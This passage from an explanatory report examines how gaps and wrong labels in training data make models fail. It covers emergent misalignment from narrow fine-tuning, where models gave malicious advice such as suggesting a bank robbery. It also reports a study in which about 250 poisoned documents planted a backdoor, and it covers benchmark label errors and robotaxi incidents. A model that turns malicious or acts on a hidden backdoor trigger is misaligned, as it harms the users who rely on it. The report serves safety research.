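Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how signals pass through the layers. Trained weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions, and the internal representations of familiar inputs lie largely along them. Those of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks the researchers examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant guess.

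Kang and colleagues limit their claim to inputs with many dimensions, such as images, so it does not contradict the results of Müller and colleagues, whose inputs were single numbers. Kang and colleagues report exceptions even among many-dimensional inputs, including images deliberately altered to fool a network.

Drifting towards a constant makes a network less variable, but not correct. It is useful only if the constant leads to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues give an example with ten equally common classes, where a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0. A network that predicts the score of each action has these averages to fall back on:

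- choosing any particular class: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5
- abstaining: 0

It therefore abstains by default. On four data sets, such networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in their training data. They scored much lower on unfamiliar inputs.

A pedestrian detector's default output could be dangerous. If 2 percent of its training examples contain a pedestrian, the best constant guess is "no pedestrian" with 98 percent confidence. Suppose the team instead trains a network to predict the penalty for each action, where braking needlessly scores 1 and failing to brake for a pedestrian scores 100. The average penalty is 0.98 for braking and 2 for driving on, so the default is to brake. If only 0.5 percent of the examples contain a pedestrian, the default is to drive on. Developers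 can calculate the default before training, but they still have to decide whether sudden braking is safe in traffic.

The network also may not reach its default. A child in rain at night looks much like other things in the training images, so the detector may respond to that partial resemblance instead.

More evidence can make a learner more confident in a wrong answer if its training data did not include the true possibility. Müller and colleagues describe an ideal statistical learner that knows only two kinds of coin, one landing heads 30 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If it starts with no preference and sees a fair coin land heads 50 times in 100 tosses, it favours the 60 percent coin by odds of almost 800 to 1.

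### Predicting failures from internal representations

These experiments used networks much smaller than current language models. More recent work has examined whether a language model's internal representations can be used to predict where it will fail. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied combinations of familiar concepts, such as a fact and the language in which a question is asked. They represented each concept by a direction in the model's internal activity and measured the angles between these directions. They hypothesized that concepts remain easy to separate when their directions are nearly at right angles, and interfere with each other when their directions are similar.

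Lu and colleagues first trained small models on artificial commands built from words such as "jump", "left" and "twice". The training data always had 100,000 examples but covered between 4 and 80 percent of the possible commands. Accuracy was lowest on the combinations with the most interference, and rose almost steadily as the researchers included combinations with less interference. Larger language models showed a similar pattern when answering questions that require two facts and when recalling facts in different languages.

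The method ranks combinations by risk without testing each one, which could help developers choose what to test or what data to collect. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular combination, and the researchers still needed a validation set to choose which layer to measure.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Fine-tuning a language model can change its behavior on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws users had not asked for. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes.

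The fine-tuning data lacked ordinary conversation, although the original model had certainly trained on it. Fine-tuning on code changed behaviour that had previously been acceptable.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. They tested models trained on these answers with 44 prompts, and counted responses as misaligned if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wrong advice in every subject caused broad misalignment, while correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding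 a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, even though the reward contained no examples of misaligned text.

How often this happens depends heavily on the model, the data and the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They excluded test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they calculated

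shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so a rise from 20 to 60 percent gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. Models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no shift.

Across these models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on eight questions from the original study, compared with 0.18 for training on incorrect financial advice. Yet the models trained on insecure code shifted by an average of 0.18 on discrimination, which the eight questions did not reveal.

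Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. They also used language models to judge the answers. Ministral lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may account for part of its high score. The near-zero result for Qwen may partly reflect a fine-tuning method that left much of its unusual architecture unchanged.

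### Competing explanations for emergent misalignment

The dot-product calculation suggests one test of the mechanism. In a whole network, a small training step on one example changes the loss on another roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, the lists of weight changes that each example calls for. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of harmful answers to unrelated questions. In 86.5 percent of random pairings in a Mistral model, the insecure example resembled the harmful answers more than the secure one did. The figure was 60.4 percent in a Qwen model, compared with 50 percent by chance. The models had already been through the fine-tuning, so these results do not show that anyone could have predicted the harm beforehand. They also do not explain why code and harmful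 advice should have similar gradients.

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model learned in pretraining. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, they found a feature they call the "toxic persona". It was active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models.

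The experiment with insecure code for teaching supports a related explanation, that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code itself. Soligo and colleagues propose another, that general misalignment fits the fine-tuning data more easily and stably than a rule limited to one subject. Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) but found no strong run that fitted the narrow data equally well with less broad misalignment.

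*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the effect is ordinary generalization to similar inputs. Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how far the model's representation of each of 822 prompts lay from the average representation of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average received more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 for the original models. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that worked best, so the harmfulness of the answer to a single prompt is harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues also found that activity before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

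The format of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either requests for advice or programming tasks. On average, the programming version caused about half as much misalignment as the advice version, which was closer in format to the test questions.

Evidence is mixed on whether all misaligned models share one mechanism. In one model, Olmo, the internal directions associated with misalignment were similar after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but unrelated after training on bad medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads (components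 that pass information between words) were in the same locations in every fine-tuned model it examined.

Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. Only the fine-tuned models showed a consistent relation between distance and harmfulness, which counts against a complete switch to an evil persona. The result does not rule out a persona that becomes more active when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data, so both explanations may be partly right.

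Some of the measured emergent misalignment may be an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle, and suggests that surface properties of the data and the choice of test contribute to it. The paper also found no stable internal sign that misalignment was about to appear.

The misalignment can also be easy to reverse, at least on standard tests. Wang and colleagues eliminated it in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that when GPT-4o had been trained on mixtures containing insecure code, adding a code template to the prompt made it give misaligned answers to the same questions more often. A repaired model that passes a test of ordinary conversation may therefore still misbehave when a prompt looks like its old training data.

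## Wrong labels and other errors in the data

A network can learn the wrong behaviour even from a data set that covers every condition in the operating context, because training fits the network to its labels whether or not they are what the developers intended. A wrong label trains the network towards a particular wrong output, unlike a missing condition, which leaves the output for that condition unspecified.

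### How labels go wrong

The simplest errors are random slips, such as an annotator pressing the wrong key. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) describes the standard model of random noise, in which every label is equally likely to be wrong, whatever the input and its correct label. Real errors are usually less even, because people confuse related classes, such as letters and memos, and make more mistakes on difficult inputs. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one.

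Other errors are systematic and can affect a whole condition. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a medical benchmark whose labels came partly from software. The code for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates a patient's level of consciousness, counted one value twice, so the score was too high. Adding patients would not dilute such an error, because the same code would calculate their labels too.

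Some labels are right in one place or period and wrong in another. The date 03/04/2026 means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States, so a network trained on British forms will misread American ones even if all its labels were correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) calls this *concept shift*, meaning that the labels change while the classes of input stay the same. Labels can also go out of date. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a category for exam questions that later theoretical results invalidated, and an audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) allowed the rating "outdated". An auditor who checks labels only against the rules that applied when people wrote them will miss the problem.

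Someone may also corrupt the data deliberately, choosing errors that produce a behaviour the developers do not want.

### The same error rate with opposite results

Suppose the pedestrian team fills the gap in its data and now has 10,000 images, 500 of which show a child in rain at night. Annotators have wrongly marked 5 percent of the 10,000 images as containing no pedestrian.

| How the errors fall | Wrong among the 500 images of children in rain at night | Wrong among the other 9,500 |
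|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 25 (5%) | 475 (5%) |
| Concentrated | 500 (100%) | 0 (0%) |

A classifier trained on enough data learns roughly how often each label occurs among similar inputs. Suppose a data set of pedestrian images is complete and 95 percent of its labels are correct. If the errors are spread evenly, the classifier should be about 95 percent confident when a pedestrian is present, whatever the conditions, and its most likely answer is right. But if the errors are concentrated so that every example of a child in rain at night is labeled as having no pedestrian, the classifier learns to give that wrong label. This could easily happen if annotators cannot make out small, dark figures through a wet lens.

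As with a network's average error, a low overall rate of wrong labels can hide a much higher rate in a rare condition. If a condition makes up 0.1 percent of the data, all of its labels could be wrong with an overall error rate of only 0.1 percent.

Researchers have only recently begun to test this pattern. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces an experiment in which up to 60 percent of the labels in minority groups are wrong and no errors are added elsewhere. It describes the problem as overlooked.

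Labeling errors in real data cluster in particular categories. Larson and Leach reviewed all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, a standard document-classification collection drawn from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. They found that about 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong, but the rate was 1.5 percent for résumés and 31.3 percent for letters. The original release did not define its 16 categories, so these rates depend on Larson and Leach's own criteria.

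### How much label noise networks tolerate

Networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, and each of the nine wrong digits appeared about 10 times. The network still reached 91 percent accuracy on a clean test set. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 85 percent with ten random labels for each correct one.

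A short calculation explains why. Suppose there are K classes and a fraction η of labels switches to one of the other classes at random. If an input truly belongs to a class with probability p, it carries that class's label with probability

η/(K − 1) + [1 − ηK/(K − 1)] · p

As long as the expression in square brackets is positive, the class with the highest p is also the most common label. This holds when η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90 percent for ten classes. In the experiment with digits, η was about 89 percent. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that when η is below (K − 1)/K, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows without limit.

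More noise requires more correct labels. To reach 90 percent accuracy on the digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty. They added wrong labels to a fixed number of correct ones, but in practice errors usually replace correct labels, which does more harm.

Consistent labelling errors do more damage than random ones because they do not cancel out. When Rolnick and colleagues biased the wrong labels towards particular digits, accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) tested the extreme case on CIFAR-10, giving all the mislabelled images in a class the same wrong label. With one wrong label for every correct one, accuracy was 40.72 percent, compared with 85.35 percent when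 the wrong labels were random. The lower figure is close to what random guessing between the correct label and the equally common wrong one would produce.

Consistent errors can also do harm well below that point, especially on ambiguous inputs. Suppose an image belongs to class A with 60 percent probability and class B with 40 percent. If annotators label 20 percent of A's examples as B, the labels for such images will be 48 percent A and 52 percent B, and the network's prediction will change from A to B. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites a finding by Oyen and colleagues that 20 percent noise of this kind can reduce test accuracy by up to about 20 percent.

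### Deliberate corruption and the size of the data set

Rolnick and colleagues assumed that the errors were not deliberate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied deliberate ones. The team, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models on data that included a small number of corrupted documents. The documents were meant to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase.

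Souly and colleagues found that the number of corrupted documents needed to attack a model hardly changed with the model's size. About 250 were enough for every model they tested, and 100 were not. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data, which would mean that attacking larger models requires many more documents because they train on more text.

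| Model size | Training text | Share of the text in 250 corrupted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | about 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | about 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

(Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.)

Both models had the backdoor, although more than 99.99 percent of each training set was clean. The proportion of bad data was over 20 times smaller in the larger model's training set, but this did not protect it.

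The 5 percent example suggests why. If the phrase almost never occurs in ordinary text, nearly all training examples that contain it are corrupted. More clean text lowers the overall error rate without adding examples that contradict the corrupted ones. Ordinary test sets are also unlikely to contain the phrase, so the model can perform normally on them.

The number of corrupted examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. The models they trained from scratch had at most 13 billion parameters, and the backdoors in those models only made them produce gibberish, so the results do not show how many corrupted documents it would take to cause subtler behaviour in today's largest models.

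### Errors in ten common test sets

Test labels come from much the same processes as training labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used image, text and audio datasets.

1. For each example, they obtained class probabilities from a model that had not trained on it.
2. From these they estimated how often each class received each wrong label, and flagged the examples whose labels looked least plausible.
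3. They showed flagged examples to five paid online workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. For the two largest collections, the workers checked only a sample.

On average, the workers rejected 51 percent of the flagged labels.

| Test set | Contents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs | 0.54% |
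| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sounds | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

The average of 3.3 percent is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged examples, which made up most of the data. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16 percent of the labels, which would bring ImageNet's total to nearly 20 percent. In more than half of these problem cases, though, the given label was defensible and a second label also fit.

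Correcting the errors hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it almost reversed their order on the images with a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes more thoroughly. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if images with a clear correction made up about 9 percent of the test set instead of 2.9 percent.

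Part of this reversal may come from how the images were selected. The audit used a ResNet-50 to flag suspect ImageNet labels and propose corrections, so a corrected label is usually one that ResNet-50 already ranked above the original. This favours ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels, and probably also the similar ResNet-18.

As models improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined 103 models on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48 percent of errors were on images whose labels an audit had flagged as wrong.

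### Failures that the test invents

A wrong answer key can make a correct answer count as a failure. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to review questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. In three tests based on public exercises, 148 of 152 such cases came from faulty questions, answer keys or grading software, and the other four were the model's errors. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the same quantity written as √6·P/18.

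On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent, mostly because 86 of the 202 questions were removed. The number of correct answers stayed about the same, at roughly 95 before and 91 after. Removing unanswerable questions is reasonable, but the physicists reviewed only questions the model had failed, so any flawed questions it had passed remained in the test.

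Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They accepted 668 as released, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. The average accuracy of eight models was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or answer had been wrong.

Programming tests have similar faults, although their "labels" are programs that check the submitted code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because a model often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of those reviewed. One check required a function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating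 signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a label is wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used three language models to review 450 suspicious examples from a test of which answer people prefer. One model marked 191 of the labels as wrong, but all three agreed on only 38.

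### Failures that the test hides

Errors in a test set can also conceal unfaithful behaviour. If the pedestrian team sets aside 2,000 of its images at random, about 100 will show a child in rain at night. With concentrated errors, all of them have the label "no pedestrian". A detector that misses all these children but is otherwise perfect scores 100 percent, while one that finds every pedestrian scores about 95 percent, so a team relying on test scores would choose the detector that misses the children.

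Something similar has probably happened with RVL-CDIP. The best reported model matches 98.8 percent of the test labels. If about 10.5 percent of those labels are wrong, the model must reproduce nearly nine-tenths of the errors.

Other defects in RVL-CDIP raise scores even when the labels are correct. About 35 percent of the test documents have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. Most pages also carry identification codes from the lawsuits, and a classifier that used only information from these codes reached 69 percent accuracy, compared with about 6 percent by chance. One leading model's accuracy fell 11 percentage points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. A network can learn to predict correct labels from incidental features like these codes or the ink marks around skin lesions.

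Incomplete checks in programming tests let unfinished work pass. Engineers in OpenAI's second audit identified this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks.

Noise can also hide real failures by giving developers a reason to ignore them. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older tests that developers had largely stopped using because the remaining errors seemed to be noise. On most of these tests, faulty questions or labels caused more than half of the apparent errors. But on 300 school mathematics problems, the models still averaged about five genuine errors after the cleaning, down from ten before it. They also found that three models, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first one more than 85 percent of the time. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and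 current ones may not make these mistakes.

A model that gives the expected answer to a faulty question may have seen that answer in training. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which stronger models matched the answer key less often than weaker ones. Across 114 models and seven tests, 81 percent of the flagged questions were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the others. One model, built to score other models' answers, matched 78 percent of the wrong labels, while similar models matched 38 percent. It may have trained on the test data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to that test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that should have been almost impossible to solve from their descriptions, and treats this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions.

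How much wrong labels affect rankings depends on how close the models' scores are. In *From Small to Large*, removing 125 questions with disputed answers raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points but barely changed their order. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that when the leading systems are within a point of each other, a few percent of wrong labels can decide which comes first.

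Checking every label is expensive, so most of these audits start with the labels that models disagree with. This method is good at finding correct predictions that were counted as errors, but it is much less likely to find a wrong label that the models have learned to reproduce. A detector trained on the pedestrian team's concentrated errors would agree with all 100 wrong test labels, so the audit would not flag them. To find them, the team would have to check a sample of labels from each condition, including those where the detector appears to make no mistakes.

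## Failures of deployed systems in conditions their data missed

Gaps and wrong labels that a test set shares with the training data can stay hidden until people use the system. Crash investigations, recall filings and hospital studies show that a weakness mattered in practice, which no laboratory experiment can do. However, these sources seldom show that missing training data caused the weakness.

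To blame a failure on a gap in the training data, an investigator would have to know that the failed component was learned, that the condition was missing or rare in its training data, and that the component would have worked with better data. Retraining can test the last point, but crash investigators rarely attempt it. A deployed vehicle also relies on hand-written rules, maps, sensors with physical limits and often human supervisors, any of which can fail in unusual conditions.

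Field records also tend to count failures but not the encounters that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Waymo, its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles would occur about twice a week, so a handful of incidents can come from a very rare condition.

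### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting, but no crosswalk where she was crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

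| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
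| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car detected her in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds ahead.

The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated it as static. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its previous positions and started again. This happened repeatedly with the woman, whose successive positions would probably have shown that she was crossing the road, whatever class the system gave her.

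The system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

A better prediction could have prevented the crash even with the car's modest limits on automatic braking. Its software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase the braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Stopping from 44.6 miles per hour within these limits takes about 42 metres. The car was roughly 47 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the system expected a bicycle to continue along the next lane. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. (These distances follow from the recorded speeds and ignore any delay in processing.)

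By then, two further rules limited braking. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

The NTSB report describes how the driving system combined cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to classify objects, but it doesn't identify any component as a neural network or describe any training data. The changes in classification may well have come from a learned classifier trained on few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, but the report contains no evidence for or against this. The rules about previous positions, goals and braking look like ordinary design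 decisions, and they would have caused problems with any classifier whose output fluctuated.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable. Neither change required new training data. More images of people with bicycles might have stabilised the classification, but keeping the positions made unstable classification less dangerous.

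Human supervision failed too. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing factors. The operator had looked down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensor performance, and found that the factory braking would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

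Uber's test vehicles had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Those trips should have covered the road layout thoroughly, but they may not have included many people crossing between junctions at night, let alone with a bicycle. Counting trips or miles would therefore have overstated how well the data covered the operating context.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat stopped beside such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to children who were getting off.

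In a recall filing covering 3,067 vehicles, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes moved off while waiting for school buses. The cars have features that stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

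According to this account, the cars stopped or slowed for the bus and then prioritised a different aim, which suggests that the problem was not simply a failure to recognise school buses. The older features had not produced this behaviour before the August release, so the new prediction method was a necessary part of the problem. If that method was learned, its training data may have contained too few encounters with stopped school buses, but the filing does not mention training data, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

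Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It also improved how the cars behave around school buses in other ways.

In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had stopped correctly and sent the right query, so the incident provides little evidence about its training data, although a count of violations would not distinguish it from the earlier ones.

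NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency found that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of violations. Waymo had deployed the faulty software widely for only about two months before the update, and the later period was probably much longer, so even a lower rate could have produced most of the total.

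Estimating the rates would require the number of incidents and of encounters with stopped school buses in each period. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing. It also quotes Waymo as saying the company has received no citations since March.

### Closed lanes, floods and poor visibility

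Freeway construction zones caused problems again after a recall. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said such behaviour occurred because the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, did not recognise the roadworks, or both.

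The "and/or" covers two different faults. If a car fails to recognise roadworks, a gap in its training images is a plausible cause. If it recognises them but steers into them to avoid something else, the fault is in how it weighs hazards, which Waymo may have trained from data or written by hand. Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones a higher priority and lowering speeds. It also changed how it handled planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help, so even complete success would not have shown which change mattered.

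Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June. Its next recall covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that it followed eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred the company's cars from its freeways from 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entry into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo also suspended freeway trips elsewhere, and for now the recall's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways. A second recall, issued the same day as the first, concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

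Waymo had already used a similar remedy for floods. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody inside, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes this as an interim remedy while the company develops a final one.

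Such a restriction narrows the operating context without improving the system. Developers can impose it without knowing whether data, rules or sensors were at fault, but it works only if they can predict where the condition will occur. That is easier for a planned closure or a forecast storm than for a police officer who steps into the road.

Failures in poor visibility may be caused by the sensors rather than by gaps in the training data. Four crashes led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2024 into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, responds to poor visibility. The agency has since upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, and in July 2026 it asked Tesla for more information in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It is concerned that the system may not detect its own reduced performance and alert the driver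 in time.

FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports nine incidents that may be linked to the problem, including one fatal crash, and six more that NHTSA was still examining. The cars rely on cameras without radar. Training cannot recover a pedestrian the camera did not capture, but better data might help a network interpret a faint image or recognise that the image has become too poor to rely on.

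Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled its software in July 2026 because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke near emergency scenes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) leaves the cause blank, as do the three Waymo filings on school buses, construction zones and floods. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, for an earlier Waymo recall over collisions with chains and gates, has only "NR" in that field. These filings therefore don't show whether gaps in training data caused the failures.

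### Clinical models in other hospitals

Hospital records can provide better evidence than road incidents, because researchers can run a model on every record and count its successes as well as its failures. In an *external validation*, they test a model on patients from a hospital or period that its developers did not use.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used warning system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The software company Epic had built the model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' electronic records. The model is a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, and not a deep network. But it also learned its weights from data, which covered about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

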